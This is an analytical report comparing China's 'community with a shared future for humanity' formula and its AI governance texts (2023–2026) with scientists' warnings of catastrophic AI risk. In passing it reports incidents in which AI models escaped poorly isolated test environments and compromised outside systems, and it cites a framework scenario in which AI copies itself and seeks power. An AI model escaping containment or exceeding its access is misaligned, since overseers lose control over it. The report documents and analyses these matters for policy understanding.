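# China's "shared future for humanity" language and the idea of AI as a threat to everyone

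## Background: two ways of speaking about humanity and AI

"Community with a shared future for humanity" is the official English name of a Chinese foreign-policy formula, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*. According to the formula, all countries share one fate and should therefore govern the world together. Xi Jinping, who leads the Chinese Communist Party and the state, has made it the stated goal of Chinese diplomacy, and his government has applied it to subjects as different as public health and the oceans. In October 2023, the government applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) through the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in Beijing.

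In the same years, a growing number of AI scientists in China and the West warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm to everyone. Like Chinese officials, they speak of humanity as a whole and ask states to act together. The two groups' language now overlaps so much that a Chinese diplomat's statement about AI can sound like one of these scientists' warnings. It is hard to tell whether the diplomat means the same thing, because Chinese officials had used the phrase "shared future for humanity" for other purposes for about a decade before they applied it to AI.

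### The formula and its history

Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, used the phrase before Xi did, in his report to the Party's 18th congress on 8 November 2012, according to Chen's *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of official language. Hu asked each country to accommodate the legitimate concerns of others while it pursued its own interests. Elsewhere in the report, he used a shorter form of the phrase for relations between the mainland and Taiwan. Xi took the idea abroad in March 2013, in a speech in Moscow about a "global village" of interdependent countries. Qian Gang, a researcher of Chinese political language, found that the phrase had no special weight in 2013 and 2014. By the end of 2018, it topped a Chinese language magazine's list of the year's phrases.

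The Communist Party added the phrase "shared future for humanity" to its charter in 2017. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, added it to the preamble of the state constitution by 2,958 votes to two, according to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018). The clause is in a paragraph on foreign policy. It follows the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include respect for sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs, and precedes a pledge to oppose imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism. Chinese scholars disagree about whether the preamble has legal force, so the clause is best read as a statement of direction.

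The phrases around the formula in that paragraph suggest that the Party has in mind a community of states, each with the right to rule at home as it sees fit. Chen reads the formula as a restatement of older Chinese positions on sovereignty and non-interference in more liberal-sounding language, with individual rights placed below the interests of the nation. In 2018, legislators also wrote the Communist Party's leadership into the main body of the constitution for the first time. Nothing in the formula requires a government to accept outside supervision of what it does within its borders, which is a large part of what many scientists now want for AI.

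The word *mingyun* means fate or destiny, and early official translations rendered it that way. Xi's Moscow speech appeared in English with "common destiny", and a speech to Indonesia's parliament that October with "shared destiny". For his address to the United Nations in September 2015, the translators changed to "shared future". Chen attributes the change to the English word "destiny", which suggests inevitability and might have fed suspicions of expansionism. Later English versions also vary. China Daily's *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) has "humanity" where NPC Observer has "mankind", and a government white paper of 2023 has "global community of shared future". All of these translate the same seven Chinese characters. The word "future" can mislead people reading in English, because it sounds like something people can still plan, while *mingyun*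 is closer to something that will befall them all.

Xi has since built three programmes on the formula. The Global Development Initiative (2021) concerns poverty, food, health and the UN's development goals. The Global Security Initiative (2022) promotes dialogue and partnerships in place of military alliances. The Global Civilization Initiative (2023) calls for respect for different civilizations and rejects the idea that one set of political values suits all of them. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson presented the AI proposal of October 2023 as part of the effort to advance both the shared-future vision and these three initiatives (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

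When UN members drafted a declaration for the organisation's 75th anniversary in 2020, India and five Western countries objected to the phrase "shared vision for a common future" because, Chen reports, it sounded to them like Chinese political language.

### The survival of civilization, before AI

Some Chinese statements on AI sound alarmed because the "shared future for humanity" language they use already had an alarmed tone. The best evidence is the government's fullest account of the idea, *A Global Community of Shared Future*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published on 26 September 2023. Its preface describes a planet facing "immense and unprecedented crises" and calls the survival of human civilization "an existential issue that must be squarely faced", without mentioning AI.

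The crises they describe are mostly the work of states: a "peace deficit", with humanity under threat of nuclear war; a "development deficit", which they blame partly on countries that cut supply chains; a "security deficit" made worse by a revived Cold War mentality; and a "governance deficit". They write that self-destruction is certain if the pursuit of power and profit turns into vicious competition or armed conflict. They call for solidarity among states and an end to what they call hegemonic thinking, of which they accuse "certain countries" without naming the United States.

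The white paper mentions AI three times. It lists AI among the technologies that have drawn countries closer together, and it notes in half a sentence that sound governance of AI is lacking. In a passage on economic globalization, it calls for rules that keep innovation consistent with human values and guard "the red line of human security". This third mention comes closest to a warning, but the white paper does not explain what might cross the line or connect AI with the survival of civilization. It also does not give AI a "community" of its own, as it does for health, cyberspace, nuclear security and the oceans.

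Xi announced the AI Initiative 22 days later. So when a Chinese text on AI mentions the fate of all humanity, the wording may simply come from the "shared future for humanity" formula. It could still express real fear of AI, but readers can't tell from the wording alone.

### The shared-threat framing in five elements

The scientists' way of speaking needs an equally exact description. The shared-threat framing is the claim that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm to all of humanity, so that states should put avoiding it above their rivalry. It has five elements:

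1. All of humanity is at stake.
2. The harm could be catastrophic or irreversible.
3. The danger can come from the AI systems themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.
4. Avoiding the harm outranks rivalry between states.
5. Limits should bind everyone, including whoever calls for them.

The third element covers what researchers call loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese), when AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

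Few warnings contain all five. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Its signatories ask for the "risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Extinction" covers the first two elements completely, and "global priority" partly covers the fourth. But "from AI" leaves open whether a machine or a human misuser does the damage, and the statement proposes no limits. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could sign it without committing their companies to any restriction. It would be unfair to hold a Chinese government text to a stricter standard than this statement.

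A letter of 13 October 2026 has almost the opposite profile. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, attributes the letter to a series of incidents in which models got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. These incidents are actual cases of the third element. The signatories also argue that voluntary commitments are not enough and want every organisation that develops or tests such models to adopt strict containment at once, which is the fifth element. The reported demands do not mention extinction.

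Not all scientists accept the framing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, declined to sign the October letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering mistakes and sees no existential threat in them, according to *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

The 2023 white paper already has the first and second elements of this list and a version of the fourth, without any particular concern about AI. It lacks the third. On the fifth, it demands restraint from other powers and describes China as a country that has never sought hegemony and never will. The third and fifth elements are therefore the most useful for telling the two vocabularies apart. A Chinese official who speaks of humanity's common fate may be repeating a slogan, but goes beyond it by saying that AI systems could escape human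 control or by accepting a limit on Chinese developers.

### Who speaks for China

Many people speak about AI on China's behalf or from inside its institutions. Their offices are a rough guide to how much weight their words carry.

Xi's statements have the most authority. Officials below him repeat and elaborate his phrases, so a new expression in one of his speeches is an instruction as much as an opinion. The Politburo ranks next. It is the Party's leading body of about two dozen people, which sets policy collectively and sometimes invites experts to brief it. The premier, Li Qiang, the second-ranked official, runs the government. He opened the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, an AI safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. White papers from the State Council, which Li heads, commit the whole government.

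Ministries and regulators come below them. The Foreign Ministry states China's position to other countries, and its spokespeople work from agreed lines, but it does not regulate Chinese AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates them and also polices what people may publish online, so the same officials deal with dangerous AI and unwelcome speech. This matters because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". The Administration's binding rules are better evidence of policy than its guidance documents. Standards bodies work out technical details, and their standards are often voluntary until a regulator requires them.

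The idea of loss of control shows why rank is worth tracking. It entered a Chinese AI safety framework in September 2024, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, in a scenario where future AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. NDTV's *Explained*, which carries a Reuters account of Chinese policy, reports that the idea appeared in an expanded framework a year later and then in the country's highest-level political messaging. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", in the translation given in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants international limits on AI. The idea took almost two years to move from a technical document to the top leader's speech, where it means more but is less specific.

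Scholars at state-linked institutes have looser ties to policy. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), published through an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong Ting, for example, argues that the apparent agreement on AI risk at international conferences hides a paradox. An article like this may reflect official thinking, an idea being tried out, or one academic's view, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

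The scientists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in England in 2023. The participants warned of "unacceptable risks to humanity" from uncontrolled AI development, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Participants at a later meeting in the series, held in Venice in 2024, went further, warning that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", as quoted by Futurism. Yao and Zhang also sit on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety research whose contributors take part "in their individual capacities".

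Chinese authors have also described AI as a threat to everyone, so the idea is not just a Western import. But their signatures don't commit any ministry to it. At most, they show what some well-connected people believe and may be telling officials in private. At least one such connection is on record. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the Shanghai conference three months later that self-improving AI could escape control.

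A reader who ignores the rank of Chinese sources can find support for almost any view of China in a single week's news. On 13 September 2026, after American AI executives had called for slower development, the state newspaper Global Times condemned the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The same day, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet about the danger that American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. On 14 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering". A day later he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Rank helps a reader weigh some of these statements, but not Guo's two remarks, which carry the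 same rank and support different views.

### The American position since 2025

Chinese officials make their appeals with the United States especially in mind. The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The American plan describes AI as a race that the United States must win. It calls for exporting American technology to allies, countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that write rules for AI, and enforcing controls on advanced chips more strictly. It also calls for government experts to examine frontier models, the most capable of their time, for risks to national security.

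In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. This makes China's statements harder to interpret. As long as Washington refuses global governance, Beijing can recommend it with little risk of having to follow through.

Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before Trump returned to office, and tightened the rules a year later. Xi announced the AI Initiative the day after the rules were tightened, according to Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative*. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again. That December, Trump said he would permit sales of a more powerful chip but not the newest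 generation. Chinese officials regard the controls as an attempt to keep their country behind, and they often make this complaint when they discuss fairness in AI.

The administration has also preferred voluntary arrangements at home. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report. The following month, the administration lifted a block on giving American models to Britain's AI Security Institute so that the institute could again test them early, according to TVN24.

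## What China's official texts say, set beside the scientists' warnings

Between October 2023 and July 2026, China presented its position on AI to the rest of the world in four main texts: the 2023 Initiative, a declaration that the city of Shanghai released in July 2024, the 2025 Action Plan, and Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

All four texts have something in common with the scientists' warnings, but what they share differs. In 2023 the resemblance was in what Chinese officials wrote about humanity, and in 2026 it was in what Xi said about control. The two texts in between have little of either. The official English translations are sometimes milder than the Chinese and sometimes give safety more prominence, which complicates the comparison.

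### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Five days later, in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Ambassador Zhang Jun asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative to the General Assembly. Two years later, China (2025) submitted the same text to a UN commission on science and technology, so the government evidently still supports it.

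The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three opening paragraphs and eleven proposals. The sentence that sounds most like a scientist's warning is in the first paragraph, where the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity". The wording is stronger in the ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, where AI governance bears on the *mingyun*, or fate, of *all* humanity. The translators dropped "all" and changed "fate" to "future", as they had done with the "shared future" formula since 2015.

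Even in Chinese, though, the sentence says only that how countries govern AI will affect everyone's fate. That would be true whether AI could kill everyone or poor countries merely missed out on its benefits, and the Initiative does not say which is meant. It calls the risks "unpredictable" and the challenges "complicated", right after a clause on the "huge opportunities" that AI brings. One paragraph later, *mingyun*, the most alarming word in the Initiative, appears again as the key word of the slogan "a community with a shared future for mankind", which the Initiative presents as the goal that AI governance should serve.

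In a May 2024 interview, Lang Ping, a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that the Initiative takes into account the survival and development of humanity as a whole, along with international security. *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), on lcbackerblog, reproduces the interview with a rough translation. But Lang's examples of AI risk were fake news, privacy and intellectual property, and Lang argued that a country with enough capacity to handle risks can embrace them and need not fear them. So a well-informed Chinese reader could take the words about humanity's fate seriously without thinking of machines that escape human control.

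The fifth proposal calls for a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and tells research and development organisations to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same sentence covers explainability, accurate data and the ability to trace what a system has done. It reads as a list of good engineering practices, and the text does not describe what would happen if control failed. Elsewhere, it warns of misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals.

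The passages on rivalry are sharper. They call for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. They oppose "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The English translation is again milder than the Chinese, which opposes "maliciously" obstructing other countries' development and "maliciously" cutting off the supply chain. The English omits the adverb both times. The Chinese also opposes using an advantage in AI technology to manipulate public opinion in other countries. The English mentions only "AI technologies", so foreign readers miss the hint that the culprit is whichever country is ahead.

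Two other passages come close to the idea that limits should bind everyone. The drafters ask all countries, "especially major countries", a group that includes China, to be prudent with military AI. They also support UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. The scientists who signed the October 2026 letter also asked for an international body, but theirs would oversee containment standards. China proposes an institution that would coordinate on development, security and governance, and does not mention what it could forbid.

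### The Shanghai Declaration

The Shanghai Declaration has the lowest rank of the four texts. The city released it on 4 July 2024 at the annual World AI Conference, according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). The English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has five sections covering development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life.

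The text begins with "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", but its safety section is narrower than that phrase suggests. The section singles out data security and privacy in its first sentence, then turns to hacking, malware, disinformation, terrorism and the theft of personal information. In nearly every case, the harm comes from a person using AI as a tool.

The Declaration comes closest to addressing loss of control in a clause about using AI to guard against AI risks, which it says should be done "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". The clause makes human supervision a condition on this one use of AI and does not mention that people might lose it. The Declaration also omits the 2023 wording about AI remaining under human control.

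In the last line, the drafters refer to humanity as a whole, hoping to "empower the common future of mankind with AI". This is close to the "shared future" formula, but it presents AI as a help to humanity rather than a threat.

The Declaration is also gentler about rivalry. It aims to "avoid technical barriers" and calls for equal rights "without any form of discrimination", but does not mention exclusive groups or coercive measures. *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (2024), a commentary on the conference by the state news agency Xinhua, was harsher. It quoted the clause on technical barriers and attacked the policy of "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for strict controls on a small number of key technologies. The host city may have preferred to leave such criticism to Xinhua because foreign guests were attending.

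### The 2025 Action Plan

The 2025 Action Plan shows how Chinese officials write about AI when they turn from principles to practical work. The 2025 conference in Shanghai formally issued it, but China's UN representative sent it to the Secretary-General four days later (United Nations, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025, the Spanish edition of the letter), so it is fair to treat it as a statement of the government's position.

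The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has thirteen points. The first six concern making and spreading AI: its opportunities, innovation, use in industry, infrastructure, open-source development and data. The next three cover energy and the environment, technical standards, and governments' use of AI. Only the tenth is about safety. The last three cover the UN's Global Digital Compact, capacity building, and the role of companies and researchers.

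Some of the other points mention safety in passing. The drafters want open-source communities to follow technical safety guidelines and governments to assess their own AI systems regularly. Under capacity building, they suggest platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments.

The tenth point is a single paragraph with a long list of tasks:

- Governments should assess the risks of AI in good time and prepare responses to them, within a safety framework that most countries recognise.
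- They should "explore" managing AI by category and tier, which generally means stricter treatment for riskier systems.
- They should build a system for testing and evaluating risks, share information about risks and threats, and develop an emergency response.
- They should improve the protection of data and personal information, including when developers collect training data.
- They should spend more on research, apply secure development standards, and make AI more interpretable (so that people can understand why a system produced a given result) and more transparent.
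- They should "explore" ways to trace AI services, in order to prevent misuse and abuse.
- They should support open platforms for sharing good practice between countries.

Much of this would help against loss of control. Testers might discover a dangerous tendency before a company released its model, and an emergency plan is useful in any emergency. The information sharing is also somewhat like the registry of serious incidents that scientists asked for in October 2026. But the same measures would suit a government that worried only about fraud, data leaks and faulty software. The only purpose the drafters give for traceability is preventing misuse by people.

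The English text does not contain the words "catastrophic", "extinction" or "loss of control". It also lacks "human control", which was in the 2023 Initiative. "Controllability" appears twice, in lists of general aims. The exact phrase "shared future" does not appear, and the nearest equivalent is a "digital and intelligent future for all".

The Chinese text, which the news site Huanqiu published as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), does not contain the Chinese words for disaster (*zainan*), extinction (*miejue*) or loss of control (*shikong*), or the "community" formula. They were therefore not lost in translation, which was a possibility given what the translators did in 2023.

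The Chinese text contains a play on words that the English translation loses. A Chinese idiom for helping each other through danger, *tong zhou gong ji*, describes people crossing a river in the same boat. The drafters replaced the boat with the globe. The translators wrote "global solidarity", which is accurate but leaves out the river and the danger. The idea of a common fate is therefore still present in the Chinese, though faintly, and the drafters apply it to the benefits of AI as much as to its risks.

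The official English also differs from the Chinese in calling AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese says that AI *can also be* one, which the newsletter Sinocism (2025) translates as "can also serve as". The official translators turned a possibility into a fact, making the text more optimistic than the original.

In the tenth point, the translators rendered the one word *anquan* as "safety" in the heading, "security" where it concerns data, and "secure" in "secure development standards". English readers therefore see a paragraph on AI safety with some data security in it, where Chinese readers see one subject throughout. The Chinese phrase for information sharing literally means "sharing of threat information", the term cybersecurity specialists use for warning each other of attacks.

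The "shared future" formula returned in September 2025, when the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) invoked "a community with a shared future for humanity" to argue for bringing AI into economic and social development. Chinese officials had not retired the phrase that July, and they did not reserve it for discussions of danger.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

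Xi himself gave the keynote at the 2026 conference, speaking to audiences in China and abroad at once. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, notes that his fullest remarks on AI had previously come in Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of those. Her comments appear in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from a Stanford University project.

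Near the start of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), Xi put four questions to humanity. In the official English, the first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese is less casual. Sinocism's edited machine translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), has "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?" Xi presents this as something that is beginning to happen and that humans must face. The other questions concern safety when algorithms take part in decisions, ethics, and the gap between rich and poor. None of the three earlier texts sets humans and machines opposite each other in this way.

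He then made four observations, the second about risk. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the same DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only briefly. She finds its prominence here notable, and adds that Xi had also given it more substantial attention a few days earlier at a national science conference.

In that second observation, Xi called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and ensure that AI is "always under human control".

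The phrase "inherent and secondary" is new in this series of texts. The Chinese, *neisheng he yansheng*, is closer to "endogenous and derivative", and it seems to separate risks that arise inside AI systems from risks that arise when people use them. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting* (2026), which the news outlet Jiemian published, supports this reading, because its passage on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) distinguishes their "endogenous security capacity" from risks "derived from their application". Arcesati thinks the phrase may be a sign that Xi worries about flaws in how developers design models. Such flaws need not involve AI turning against people, since a model's tendency to invent facts is also inherent.

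The clause on human control that China's leader used in 2026 is identical in Chinese to the one in the 2023 Initiative. Only the English changed slightly, from "remains" to "is". In the Initiative, the clause was an instruction to research organisations in the middle of a list of good practices, but the leader presented it as the purpose of a whole system of laws and warnings.

In the next sentence, Xi said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". The scientists' statements contain nothing similar. The sentence fits the paragraph more easily in Chinese, because the opening call for safe and controllable AI and the term for national security both use the word *anquan*. A listener in Shanghai heard one argument about *anquan*, in which AI should stay under human control and some countries should stop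 using security to justify restrictions. A foreign reader who quotes only the first half will make Xi sound closer to the scientists' position than he did.

The phrase "loss of control" appears once, in the last part of the speech. With AI advancing "at a staggering speed", Xi said, "we" must make oversight precise and effective and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese version, he linked these points more closely, saying that the faster AI advances, the more precise regulation must be and the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (*shikong*). Many scientists also give the pace of progress as a reason for concern.

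Xi did not ask for a slower pace, and earlier in the speech he had compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He also did not say who might lose control, of which systems, or what would follow, and he left out the scenario that the Cyberspace Administration's 2024 framework had attached to the term.

Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised a similar alarm at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but while discussing future technologies in general. She thinks the phrase most probably means that AI systems could go wrong. But she does not think the speech or other signals make it clear that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. She also points to an essay published a day earlier in the Party's leading theory journal and suggests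 a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power in an age of AI.

Her caution seems right, since the speech gives loss of control only half a sentence. Still, the mention is harder to dismiss than the earlier language about humanity, because *shikong* is not part of the "shared future" formula. Xi could have ended with "safe, reliable and controllable", as Chinese officials usually do, but someone chose to add the term.

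In one place, the official English translation makes Xi's speech sound more concerned with safety than it was. In the English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", but the Chinese uses the standard Party phrase for giving equal weight to development and *anquan*. The speech's concrete promises were about training and technology for developing countries.

The Chinese text also shows that Xi did not use the "community with a shared future" formula. He spoke of "humanity's common values" and ended with "a brighter future for humanity". The 2023 Initiative uses the formula but does not mention loss of control, which Xi raised in the 2026 speech. If he had only been repeating his diplomatic slogan, the formula and loss of control would probably have appeared in the same text.

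### Other documents from the same conference

The chair's statement has fifteen points and goes further than Xi in one respect. After repeating his words about human control, it raises frontier models' "potential threats to critical infrastructure" such as finance, electricity and telecommunications. It asks "global leading AI enterprises" to do their research "with prudence", equip their models with guardrails, and guard against "systemic risks". By July 2026, "global leading AI enterprises" would include Chinese companies. Two passages later, the statement proposes global crisis management, though in connection with terrorists and criminals. A chair's statement is the host's summary of a meeting and is not binding.

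Chinese ministries released three more documents on the day of Xi's speech. One was an action plan on AI ethics, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helped guide. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan covers ethical oversight throughout the life of an AI system, risk controls that vary by category and tier, research on explainability, privacy and bias, and safeguards for women, children and other vulnerable groups. Each country would act "in light of" its national conditions. Xinhua's account does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. A shorter summary, CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), describes the plan the same way.

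The initiative on AI agents, proposed by the Cyberspace Administration and other organisations, is more revealing, because loss of control is easier to imagine with agents than with other kinds of AI. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes its main purpose as letting agents from different companies and countries work together, through common ways of identifying them, shared technical interfaces and shared infrastructure. The initiative, which is not binding, also includes safeguards for agents' design and operation, including cybersecurity measures and ethical requirements. A scientist who feared that humans might lose control of agents would welcome a way to identify them, but might be less happy about making it easier for them to connect across borders.

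The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued the last of the three, a plan for cooperation on AI development. It has measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source technology, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xi mentioned loss of control in half a sentence on the same day that the ministries were mostly offering other countries ways to build and connect AI.

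### The texts against the five elements

The table rates each of the four texts on the five elements of the shared-threat framing, along with the scientists' one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of 2023 for comparison. "Echoed" means the text contains the claim itself, "weak" means it contains something close to it, and "missing" means it contains neither. Established policy terms such as "controllable" do not count by themselves. The ratings are this report's own, and another reader could reasonably move several of them by a step.

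| Element | 2023 Initiative | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | 2025 Action Plan | Xi's speech (2026) | *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All of humanity is at stake | Echoed: "future of humanity" ("fate of all humanity" in Chinese) | Weak: a "common future" that AI will help | Weak: "global solidarity" | Echoed: humanity must learn to live with "thinking machines" | Echoed: "extinction" |
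| 2. The harm could be catastrophic or irreversible | Weak: "unpredictable risks" | Missing | Missing | Weak: loss of control, but no consequences | Echoed: "extinction" |
| 3. The danger can come from AI systems themselves | Weak: AI should remain "under human control" | Weak: "human decision-making and supervision" | Missing: only "controllability" | Echoed: "inherent" risks, "loss of control" | Weak: "from AI" |
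| 4. Avoiding the harm outranks rivalry | Weak: joint prevention of risks, beside complaints about rivals | Weak: "global cooperation" | Weak: "global solidarity" | Weak: "common security", beside complaints about rivals | Weak: "global priority" |
| 5. Limits bind everyone, including the caller | Weak: duties for all developers and for major powers' military AI | Missing: each country makes its own rules | Missing: mostly measures to "explore" | Weak: human control "always", but no specific limit | Missing |

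The first element is the most common but the least informative, because Chinese officials speak of all humanity on almost any subject. The important change is in the third, which appeared as an engineering instruction in 2023, almost disappeared in 2025, and returned as an explicit phrase from Xi in 2026. Alarm did not rise steadily, and someone who stopped reading at the 2025 Action Plan could have concluded that the resemblance to the scientists' warnings was fading.

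The official texts are weakest on the second element, compared with the scientists' warnings. None of the four texts describes the worst outcome of advanced AI. The September 2023 white paper shows that Chinese officials had the vocabulary to do so, but when writing about AI, they used the phrase "risks and challenges".

On the fourth element, a statement of 27 March 2026 goes further than the Chinese texts. AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of state and government signed it, and The Elders, a group of former leaders, published it in Chinese as *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026). The signatories call AI a shared global challenge, not a contest between a few countries or companies. Xi said much the same when he called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country. But the signatories also tell every government that they reject outright the claim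 that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. In the Chinese texts, the countries that must change are those that form exclusive groups and overstretch national security. Chinese officials do not say that China would give up an advantage of its own to make AI safer.

The Elders' statement is also a reason not to hold Xi to too high a standard. Its signatories ask for action on peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. The catastrophes they mention would come from biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Loss of control is not one of their three areas, so on the third element Xi's speech is closer to the AI safety researchers than this statement by Nobel laureates is.

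The Chinese texts and the scientists' warnings differ most over limits. In 2025, more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state signed a Call for AI Red Lines, which Lu describes as an appeal to the UN to set binding thresholds for AI development. A threshold here is a point that no developer in any country may cross. The Chinese texts include duties to test, monitor, trace and keep control of AI, some of which would apply to Chinese and American developers alike, but they name no AI system that a Chinese company or the Chinese military should not build.

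## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the offers made with it

China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai the day before Xi spoke. A government could use such an institution to get members to agree on limits on AI, even if its speeches don't mention any. The WAICO agreement is mostly about spreading the technology. It commits members to little, but it shows what Chinese officials want governments to do together about AI.

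### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the conference that issued the 2025 Action Plan, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He had Shanghai in mind for the headquarters but gave few other details. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports his remarks, along with Geoffrey Hinton's call at the same conference for an international consortium on emerging risks. In July 2025, the two bodies could still have seemed similar.

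Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes the United States. He hoped WAICO would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) by CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. He also invoked the well-being of all humanity. His list of aims was longer than Ma's and included the guidelines that Ma had put first.

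Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's proposal. The next day Xi called the organisation a response to the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Xinhua, the state news agency, headlined its report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a large claim for a treaty with 29 signatures. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had put the number of founding members at 38, as the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported, but he did not name the 38th.

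Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force only after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026).

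If Russia's acceptance counts as a ratification, the agreement has two known ratifications and needs one more to take effect. Klerk, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but later in the same report gives it as the date of the Russian government's decree. It is more likely the date of the decree, because neither Russian report mentions a third ratification.

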